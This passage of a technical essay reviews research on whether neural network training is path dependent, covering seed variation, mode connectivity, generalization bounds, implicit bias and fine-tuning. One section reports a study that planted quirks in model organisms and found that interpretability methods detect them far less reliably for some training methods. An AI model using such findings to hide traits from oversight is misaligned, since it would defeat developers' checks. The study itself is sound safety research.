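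With feature learning, early updates change the features that later updates use, so the order of the examples can affect the result, though it need not. In the squared-weights model, a formula gives the endpoint of gradient flow at every α, and the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained moved far but still agreed on which text was hard. We can use distance to judge whether the path could matter, but we need repeated runs to find out whether it does.

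*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also stay close to its linear approximation. When it does, the order of the fine-tuning examples may matter little. The argument about random restarts doesn't apply, though, because fine-tuning starts from one particular trained model rather than a random draw.

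## Whether repeated training runs end in the same place

Researchers repeat a training run with a different random seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks can differ in their weights, in their performance on data like the training data, and in their behaviour on new kinds of input. Networks with very different weights can behave identically, and networks that perform equally well on data like the training data, such as the fitted two-weight models, can behave differently on new inputs. Forecasts about an AI system's goals concern situations unlike those in training, so only variation in behaviour on new inputs can decide between them.

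### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details and dynamics of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to the training process can greatly change how the final model generalizes. If it is low, repeated runs produce similar models, and we can reason about the outcome from a prior and the data without following the course of training.

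They suggest several mechanisms that would make it high. One is that features learned early remove the pressure to learn alternatives, because the gradient depends on the remaining error. In the two-weight model, a run from (0, 0) raises the weight on redness by 0.5, while a run from (0.8, 0) raises it by only 0.1 because the weight on doors already supplies most of the score. Another is that there may be distinct stable ontologies, meaning different ways of dividing the world into concepts that each work well enough to survive further training. A third is that some useful features consist of several steps that are worthless until all are in place, so training finds them only if the parts happen to develop for other reasons.

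Other mechanisms would make path dependence low. A sudden reorganization, as in grokking, could wipe out early circuits (groups of neurons that together perform some task). There may be one correct ontology that every run eventually reaches. Low-loss paths may also connect solutions that look very different, letting training move between them.

The answer affects what developers can do during training. If early structure persists, they can test a half-trained model for an unwanted goal, correct it, and expect the correction to last. But two laboratories would then have to follow nearly the same recipe to get the same result. If late training overwrites early structure, an early test is weak evidence about the final model, though laboratories with different recipes should get similar models. Hebbar and Hubinger also consider an intermediate possibility, in which early corrections create only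 "shallow patches" that later training erases. People who argue about which goals training produces often assume one of these cases.

Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about whether training is path dependent, and expected the answer to vary by task and architecture. They treated path dependence as a cluster of properties that may not occur together. For instance, a model's traits could be stable from the middle of training to the end but differ between runs, or they could change late in training but end up the same in every run.

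Variation between runs does not by itself favour steering, as we saw with the two-weight model. Of the properties on their list, whether the inductive bias has a closed form comes closest to separating selection from steering. If the bias has one, we can tell which of two final models is more likely by inspecting them, without working out what the network learned first.

### When a run settles into a region of weight space

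Fort and colleagues' experiment with copies of a partly trained network resembles the instability analysis that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The researchers train an image classifier for k steps, make two copies, and finish training them with different random data orders and image distortions. They then measure the error of networks along the straight line between the two results, whose weights are

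αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its ends. If the barrier is below two percentage points, they count the two networks as linearly connected.

When the copies separated at the start of training, only the smallest network, a digit classifier, passed this test. For the others, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. But the barrier vanished if the copies separated after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the copies had to separate later, after 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. Frankle and colleagues also trained copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split and got the same results, so the barrier did not vanish because late copies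 had less time to drift apart.

These barriers reflect differences in weights, which may not affect behaviour. For example, a network with two hidden neurons might multiply its input by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. If u = v = (2, 0), it multiplies by 4. If u = v = (0, 2), it also multiplies by 4, because swapping the two neurons doesn't change the sum. But halfway between them u = v = (1, 1), and the network multiplies by 2, so there is a barrier between two networks that compute the same function.

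Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, therefore also measured barriers after matching the two networks' neurons, and compared the networks' internal activations. They report an initial "chaotic" phase in which even extremely small changes to the weights reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, an effect that fades rapidly as training continues. This supports Frankle and colleagues' finding that chance matters most early in training, but it doesn't show whether the networks that diverged treat unfamiliar inputs differently.

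A critical learning period is a stretch of training when an intervention has lasting effects that it would not have later. The chaotic phase is a critical period for small random changes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) also describes a "critical learning phase" in language models, between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 of 143,000, but uses the term for a stage that its runs share. To show that the outcome becomes fixed in a given period, researchers have to intervene at different times and compare the results.

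Training can also erase the influence of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 25 different scales of starting weights and ten seeds for each. With plain SGD, a small learning rate and batches of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this gap. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam and 0.0 with a well-tuned version of SGD, which included a larger learning rate and a penalty on large weights and reached 94.2% accuracy.

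Das and colleagues explain this by how much regularization, the pressure towards some solutions over others, has accumulated during the run. For plain SGD, they measure it by

T = (1/b) · Σₖ ηₖ²

where b is the batch size and ηₖ the learning rate at step k. Raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies T by 100. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 divides it by 64 over a fixed number of epochs, because each step counts for an eighth as much and there are an eighth as many steps. So a tenfold learning rate should roughly make up for the larger batch, and it did. The gap was 22.8 points with batches of 16 and 23.8 with batches of 128 and ten times the learning rate. When both learning rates were ten times higher again, the gaps were 9.7 and 8.1.

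Whether the starting weights matter thus depends on the whole training recipe. But these experiments vary the scale of those weights and measure accuracy on images like the training images. Two seeds at the same scale might still give models that differ on other kinds of images.

### Language models trained from different seeds

If a language model fitted the distribution of its training text perfectly, its predictions would be the same whatever the random seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tested how close models come to this in practice. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and measured the average KL divergence between the models' predictions for the next token (a word or part of one).

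For the first 16 steps, the models spread their probability almost evenly over all tokens. They then became much more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. From there until about step 2,000, they grew apart as they began to use the preceding text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones ended about as far apart as they began. Predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" converged most. On rare words, the final models differed more than the untrained ones.

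The models became less alike while their loss was still falling. For example, suppose that "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next, and that two models at first give each word a probability of 0.1. If one model later gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 0.4 and 0.6, each model's average loss has dropped from 2.30 to 0.71, but the models now disagree. Models from different runs can therefore differ even when their loss is low, and these results suggest that they differ less as they get larger, at least up to 410 million weights.

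Van der Wal and colleagues studied the same family of models with ten seeds at each size, 50 runs in all. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers, both models with 410 million weights, had sudden spikes in loss during training. But models with similar accuracy often chose different answers. Agreement between models, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

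Van der Wal and colleagues found more agreement inside the models. They trained small classifiers to extract information such as parts of speech, names and sentiment from the models' activations, and this information developed similarly across seeds. They also connect the first rise in accuracy, near step 1,000, with the point when earlier research had found that induction heads form. Induction heads are components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay cited their regular appearance as evidence against path dependence.

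Fehlauer and colleagues mention a still stronger claim by Huh and colleagues (2024), that even models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on shared "platonic representations". If that is right, training runs would tend towards the same ontology. But two networks can represent the same facts and use them differently. In the two-weight model, every run receives the same information about whether an object is a door and whether it is red, but the runs still disagree about blue doors.

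Results for larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights changed and the data order stayed the same. But *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that three seeds of a 3-billion-weight model averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests. Averages can hide differences in individual abilities, and the same three seeds differed by 1.6 points on BLiMP, a grammar test.

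That work also trained some models on k-Shuffle Dyck, an artificial language of interleaved matching brackets, before training them on text. They scored 1.7 to 1.9 points higher on average than models trained only on text, in all three seeds, so the benefit was larger than the variation between seeds. The effect on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. The bracket training does not change which networks fit the text, so the gain is evidence that the route training takes affects the result, although part of it may be a head start that longer training would erase.

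*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a smaller effect from late changes to the data. Three runs started from the same 1.6-billion-weight model, which had completed 90% of its training, and finished on three non-overlapping sets of text. Their average test scores were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. This fits the results from image classifiers, in which chance matters less towards the end of training, but it again concerns only average performance.

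### Models with the same score and different rules

The clearest evidence about new inputs comes from fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

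On test sentences like the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to catch shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On sentences with subject and object swapped in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

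Some variation between seeds comes only from the limited number of test questions, since a model can be lucky with a particular set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between models, using two sizes of BERT fine-tuned 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80% for the smaller model and 2.24% for the larger. The estimated standard deviation due to real differences alone was 0.21% for the smaller and 2.08% for the larger. Luck with the questions can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66.2%, but it could explain differences of a point or so on a small benchmark.

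In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss along straight lines between the weights of McCoy and colleagues' models and found two groups. There was little or no loss barrier between models in the same group, but a large one between models in different groups. Models in the smaller group relied on word overlap, while those in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure but tended to have shortcuts of their own. The barriers, measured on ordinary test sentences, therefore helped to predict how a model would handle unusual ones.

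In similar experiments on recognizing duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues tracked the models during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary between the groups moved towards the larger one. Those near the centre of a group settled more firmly in it, which suggests that researchers could detect early which rule a model will follow. This is close to what Hebbar and Hubinger meant by stable clusters, where outcomes vary between runs but persist within each run.

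This is strong evidence of path dependence in fine-tuning, since runs with the same data and the same pretrained start learned different rules. A defender of selection can answer that each run is a random draw from the solutions near the pretrained model. To test this, researchers would have to compare the share of runs that end in each group with the volume of the corresponding region. Scherlis and Belrose found that an image classifier trained to generalize badly had a smaller neighbourhood, but Juneja and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss around a model was a poor predictor of its rule. Sharpness doesn't measure total volume, so their result doesn't settle the matter. BERT is also small by current standards, and a larger model may vary less on such sentences.

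### One trait, many training methods

Safety researchers often study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a given trait. They use these models to test whether interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, can detect the trait. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether detection depends on how the model acquired the trait.

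Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms from two language models with about a billion weights each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They gave each model organism one of three harmless quirks: a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. Six were fine-tuning on conversations that display the quirk, documents that convey it, or pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimization, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into the data for the preference-training stage of the original model.

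The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. For most models, the rate on test prompts was within six percentage points of the integrated DPO model's. They also trained 96 "students" on the answers of models with the quirk, always using the other base model, and matched their rates too.

One of the detection methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers ran each organism and its original version on prompts unrelated to the quirk and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. A second language model, which did not know the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's descriptions, and a third judged the answer. The table shows how often the second model identified the quirk correctly.

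| Models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO models | 5.6% |

The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the base model and the detection method. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Of eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

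Models that display a trait equally often can therefore differ greatly in how easily researchers can detect it in their internals. This matters for catching an unwanted goal during training, because a detection method that works on one model organism may fail on another that acquired the same trait differently. But the experiment measures how detectable the trait is, not whether the models would behave differently on new inputs. The training methods also use different data and objectives, which change the set of networks that fit, so the differences in detectability are compatible with both selection and steering.

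Changing only the order of the data is a better test of path dependence, and Szablewski and colleagues did this for the cake-baking quirk in OLMo. They trained each of the seven variants with three data orders. The models displayed the quirk in 23.0% to 33.6% of their answers, and the interpretability scores changed little between orders, much less than between training methods. This is evidence of low path dependence in this respect. However, the quirk was generally hard to detect, which leaves less room for scores to vary. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other two quirks.

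## Explaining generalization with and without the training algorithm

Experiments can compare gradient descent with random sampling only where both are feasible. To explain generalization beyond those cases, theorists try to prove that a network's error on new examples is close to its error on the training examples. Some proofs ignore the training algorithm, and others follow it step by step.

### One bound for a whole class

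Classical statistical learning theory is the formal version of training as selection. We fix a class H of functions before seeing any data, such as all the functions a given network can compute. The data rule out the members that make mistakes, and the algorithm may return any of the others. If H is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples, every member that fits them all has an error rate of at most

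(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n

on new examples from the same source. Here |H| is the number of functions in the class.

This follows because a function that is wrong on more than a share ε of all inputs gets all n random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits the data is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With 1,000 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1%.

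The same idea extends to infinite classes through uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, training error and true error are probably close for all members of the class at once. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, where capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity is different from the number of parameters, since the functions sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity. The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether the individual functions are simple, so a small class of complicated functions gets it too.

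For neural networks, the bound is usually useless. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| can be as large as 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the bound on the error rate is about 370, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take more than 200 million examples.

### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes it hard to defend the classical theory by arguing that training reaches only a small part of H. Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard image classifiers on them without changing the training settings. A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights fit 100% of the training labels, whether they were real or random. Its test accuracy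 was 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78%, or chance level, after training on random ones. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

The same procedure can therefore reach functions that fit the training images perfectly and get 90% of new ones wrong. A guarantee that covers every function the procedure can reach, for any source of data, has to allow for an error rate of 90%. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the usual forms of regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. This lowered test accuracy by a few points, but the networks still generalized, so explicit regularization can't be the main explanation.

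### A class containing only the networks that SGD finds

One could still apply uniform convergence to only the networks that SGD finds when the labels are real. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove that even this can fail. In their simplest example, each input has a short part that determines the label and a long part of D random numbers. They train a linear classifier on m examples, starting from zero weights. Training adds each input to the weights, with a plus or minus sign depending on its label.

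On a new input, the informative part contributes 4 to the score for the correct label. The random part contributes noise with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). If D is 1,024 times m, the standard deviation is 1, so the classifier misclassifies about one input in 30,000. On a training example, however, the random part matches numbers that the example added to the weights, which adds about 32 to the score for the correct label.

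If we reverse the sign of every random number in the training set and leave the labels alone, the score for the correct label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The random numbers are as likely to be positive as negative, so this altered data set was exactly as likely to come up as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for all the classifiers that training might produce on nearly all the data sets that might come up, and it can't leave out a different bad data set for each classifier. The bound therefore has to be close to 100%, although each classifier is almost always right.

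Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that learned to tell two concentric spheres apart. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, despite its low error on random test points. They also checked published bounds on networks trained on MNIST digits one example at a time. As the number of training examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds rose as m^0.68.

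These results don't contradict the classical theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one source of data. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof covers only bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and they say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization. The difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee for every model in the class on every likely data set, when we want to know how a typical trained network will do.

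### Replacing the class with a prior

The proof of the finite-class bound divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, equally among the functions. We can divide it unequally instead. Choose a prior P(h) before seeing the data, and give each function h the share δ·P(h). By the same steps, every function that fits the data has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n

so functions with a high prior probability get a better bound. In the network with seven binary inputs, the most common function comes up in just over 1% of random draws. If it fits 64 random examples, the bound on its error is about 12%. Counting all 2^128 functions equally gives 143%.

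Guess and check has a similar guarantee. Pakman and colleagues trace the argument to Berchenko and to *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo and colleagues, 2024). Let p be the probability that a single guess gives the right function, meaning the one that produced the labels. A right guess comes up after 1/p attempts on average, and the procedure stops then at the latest, because the right function fits any training set. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn without looking at the data. We can therefore put 1/p in place of |H|:

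(−ln p + ln(1/δ))/n

If −ln p = 1,000, then 60,000 examples give a bound of about 1.7%, compared with the bound of 370 we got by counting weight settings. Here p is about 10^(−434), so guess and check would never finish, but the bound depends on p only through its logarithm. Madhow and Wang's bound for random ReLU networks has the same form, with the product wdWD in place of −ln p.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a distribution Q over networks, where Q may depend on the data. They limit the average error of networks drawn from Q, and the term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the KL divergence of Q from the prior. For guess and check, Q is the posterior, which is the prior conditioned on fitting the training set S. If a random network fits S with probability P(S), conditioning multiplies the probability of each function that fits by 1/P(S), so the divergence is −ln P(S).

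This version can distinguish real labels from random ones. With ten classes and n images there are 10ⁿ labellings, and their probabilities sum to 1, so their average probability is 10^(−n). For a typical random labelling, −ln P(S) is therefore at least about 2.3n, and the bound is useless, as it should be. Real labels can have a much higher probability if the prior favours the kind of function that produced them.

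*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) obtained such bounds below 100% for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of examples, although the bounds apply to networks whose weights vary randomly around the trained values. Another approach is to train a network, compress it, and put the file size into the formula, using a prior that gives a probability of roughly 2^(−C) to any network that we can store in C bits. With 60,000 examples, a compressed file of 1,000 bytes adds about 22 percentage points to the training error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) described its own bounds of this kind as far from tight. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) guaranteed with 95% probability that a network with millions of weights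 had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

### Whether deep learning is mysterious

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) uses these bounds to argue that the random-label experiment never required anyone to rethink generalization. He reproduces the experiment's main pattern with a polynomial of order 150, trained with a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie near a simple curve, the polynomial learns the curve, because that keeps the penalty small. If the data are pure noise, it fits the noise exactly. A bound based on everything the polynomial can express would be useless, even though the polynomial's behaviour is easy to understand. The penalty creates what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not exclude any others.

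He also accepts the volume hypothesis and concludes that the implicit biases of stochastic optimization are not necessary for generalization. He cites Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiments and work in which full-batch gradient descent nearly matched SGD. The measured gaps between random sampling and gradient training weaken the first piece of evidence. The second shows that mini-batch noise is not needed, but full-batch gradient descent has biases of its own.

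Other critics doubt that a tight bound explains generalization. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) finds that the complexity term in the compression bounds stays almost flat as the training set grows, although a good measure should reflect how learning gets easier with more data. The compressed network also makes more training errors than the original, so the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than why the original generalizes. A PAC-Bayes bound based on P(S) did better, correctly ranking data sets by difficulty.

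Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem links a class's capacity to generalization whatever functions the class contains, while no comparable theorem shows that a simple individual function will generalize. Simplicity depends on the encoding, since a function with a short description in one may have a long one in another. The bounds with a prior are valid for any prior, but they are small only if the prior favours functions that fit real data. Wilson cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data lean towards low complexity, but this is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish.

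I find that the bounds with a prior also leave the optimizer's contribution open.

Wilson notes that one can compute these generalization bounds for a network found by any method. They imply that a compressible network that fits the data will do well on new examples, but they don't explain why gradient descent found a compressible network among all those that fit.

### Stability of SGD

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analyse the training process itself. They call an algorithm ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε, whatever the data set. The average gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones is then also at most ε, because a training example differs from a new one only in that the model has trained on it, and stability limits how much this can change the loss.

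To measure the stability of SGD, they compare two runs that start from the same weights and use the same random order, on data sets that differ in one example. Suppose that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and that the steps are small enough. When both runs draw the same example, the update can't push their weights further apart. When they draw the example that differs, which happens with probability 1/n, the distance grows by at most 2ηₜL, where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights. Adding this up over the run gives

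ε ≤ (2L²/n) · Σₜ ηₜ

With L = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step, the bound on the gap grows by 0.02 with each pass through the data. The bound depends on how long training lasted and how large the steps were, but the number of weights doesn't appear in it.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so two runs can drift apart even when they draw the same examples. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound if the learning rate falls at least as fast as c/t for some constant c. A run typically takes many steps before it meets the example that differs, and by then the steps are small. Leaving out constants, the bound for T steps is

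T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n

where β measures how quickly the gradient can change. If βc = 1, this is √T/n, or about 1.3% after ten passes through 60,000 examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the stability analysis to SGD with momentum.

Stability limits only the gap between the two losses. An algorithm that ignored its data would be perfectly stable and learn nothing. A more serious objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that uniform stability must hold for every data set, including one with random labels. Their networks had a gap of 90 points on such data, so training for that many passes is not uniformly stable. A useful stability bound would have to take the actual labels into account, and they note that such weaker notions of stability have been difficult to apply.

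### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Researchers can also study the algorithm by working out which solution it finds among those that fit the data. For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, as it did when it reached (1, 2) on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) answered the question for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss on data they can separate without mistakes.

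No finite weights minimize this loss, because scaling up a classifier that makes no mistakes always lowers it. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction affects the classification. Soudry and colleagues proved that, from any starting point and with a small enough learning rate, the direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

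Their argument runs roughly as follows. If we flip the sign of each input with a negative label, a correct classification always means w·x > 0. An example's pull on the weights is then proportional to about e^(−w·x), which shrinks quickly as the score grows. If the weights have length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary, their pulls are proportional to e^(−10) and e^(−15), so the nearer example counts about 150 times as much. As the weights grow, only the nearest examples still matter, and their accumulated pulls become much larger than the starting weights. The final direction is thus a combination of the nearest examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier.

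We can follow this exactly with two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), the loss e^(−w·x) for each, and very small steps. After training time t,

w₁ = ln(t + e^(a)) and w₂ = ½ ln(4t + e^(2b))

where (a, b) is the starting point. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0.5), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5.

| Training time | w₂/w₁ from (0, 0) | w₂/w₁ from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.774 | 1.271 |
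| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.607 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 10^12 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The influence of the starting point disappears, but the ratio approaches its limit so slowly that halving the remaining distance requires squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to keep training long after a classifier has stopped making training errors.

On the same two examples, guess and check with weights drawn from a bell curve finds classifiers whose directions are spread evenly between the two axes. Half of them give the new input (1, −1) a positive score and half a negative one, while gradient descent always ends with a positive score. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD, by widening the margin, kept improving networks that already fitted their training images.

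The bias depends on both the optimizer and the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam has a different bias, and that changing one weight at a time maximizes the margin under a different measure of distance. Their theorem covers linear classifiers and, in a restricted setting, the training of one layer of a deep network. It doesn't establish what bias SGD has when it trains every layer.

### Where the accounts meet

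The maximum-margin theorem identifies the solution that training approaches but does not show that this solution will do well on new data. Showing that requires a bound for classifiers with a wide margin, and the usual ones are uniform convergence bounds over a class with small weights. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the norm of the weights grows as √m, where m is the number of training examples, and this growth cancels the benefit of more data in such a bound. We can therefore know which solution the algorithm favors and still be unable to prove that it will do well on new data.

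Bounds with a prior can use the algorithm's preferences. The prior can be any distribution we fix before seeing the data, not just the distribution of the random starting weights, so we can give extra probability to functions with a wide margin, or to any others that we expect gradient descent to favour. Selection and steering then become compatible, because we learn the preferences by studying the algorithm and the bound converts them into a limit on the error. This works to the extent that we can state the preferences in advance, which is close to what Hebbar and Hubinger meant by an inductive bias with a closed form.

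A generalization bound helps less when chance events during training determine the outcome. A bound on the error for ordinary test sentences could hold for every copy of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, but it wouldn't show which copies had learned to rely on word overlap.

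## Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

Fine-tuning looks like the clearest case of steering. Every run starts from one particular trained model, and developers want to keep most of what that model can do, so they change it only a little. But a pretrained model can already produce an enormous range of outputs, and much of fine-tuning makes some of them more likely and others less. In 2026 several research groups disagreed about how much of fine-tuning is choosing among things the model can already do.

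### Small changes in few directions

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a widely used way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction

ΔW = BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and a rank r of 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The correction can change the output of W in at most eight directions.

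Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA corrections for 18 language models on 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.5% at rank 8. It changed by only 0.3 points between rank 1 and rank 64, although the number of trainable values on a 1.5-billion-weight model grew from 1.2 million to 74 million. The researchers also trained just one vector per layer, adding the same vector to the layer's activations for every input. This raised accuracy to 74.6% and required training only about 40,000 numbers for the 1.5-billion-weight model.

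To measure how many directions fine-tuning needs, researchers restrict it to a random subspace. They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Az

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and A is a fixed random matrix that turns z into a change to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that works about as well as training everything. Aghajanyan and colleagues, whom Gröger and colleagues cite, found it to be surprisingly small for language models. In an extreme case described by Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, training 13 numbers brought a model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

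The two-weight model shows why so few directions can be enough. Suppose it starts at (0.8, 0) and can move along only one fixed direction. It reaches the line a + b = 1 at (0.95, 0.05) if the direction is (3, 1), and at (0.85, 0.15) if the direction is (1, 3). One trainable number is enough in both cases because the data impose only one condition. But the direction, which the data don't determine, affects how the model scores a blue door.

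If the change in the weights is small enough, the network also responds to it almost linearly, as in lazy training. On this kernel view, pretraining supplies the features and fine-tuning only recombines them. The linear range can be narrow. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added random numbers to all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model and looked at the positions where its preferred next token changed. When the random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.001, the linear approximation predicted the new token in 89.7% of these cases. When they were six times as large, it did so in 25.3%. Trained changes are not random, so their linear range may differ.

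### A reweighting of the pretrained model's answers

Developers who fine-tune with rewards often add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. For a prompt x, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives the answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training then tries to find the distribution π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

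π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. To see why, solve this equation for π₀ and put the result into J. The objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximum is at π*.

Suppose β = 0.5, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. The exponential then multiplies the weight of a correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4. If the pretrained model gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, its probability at the optimum is 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9) ≈ 0.45. If the pretrained model gives it with probability one in a million, the probability rises only to about 7.4 in a million.

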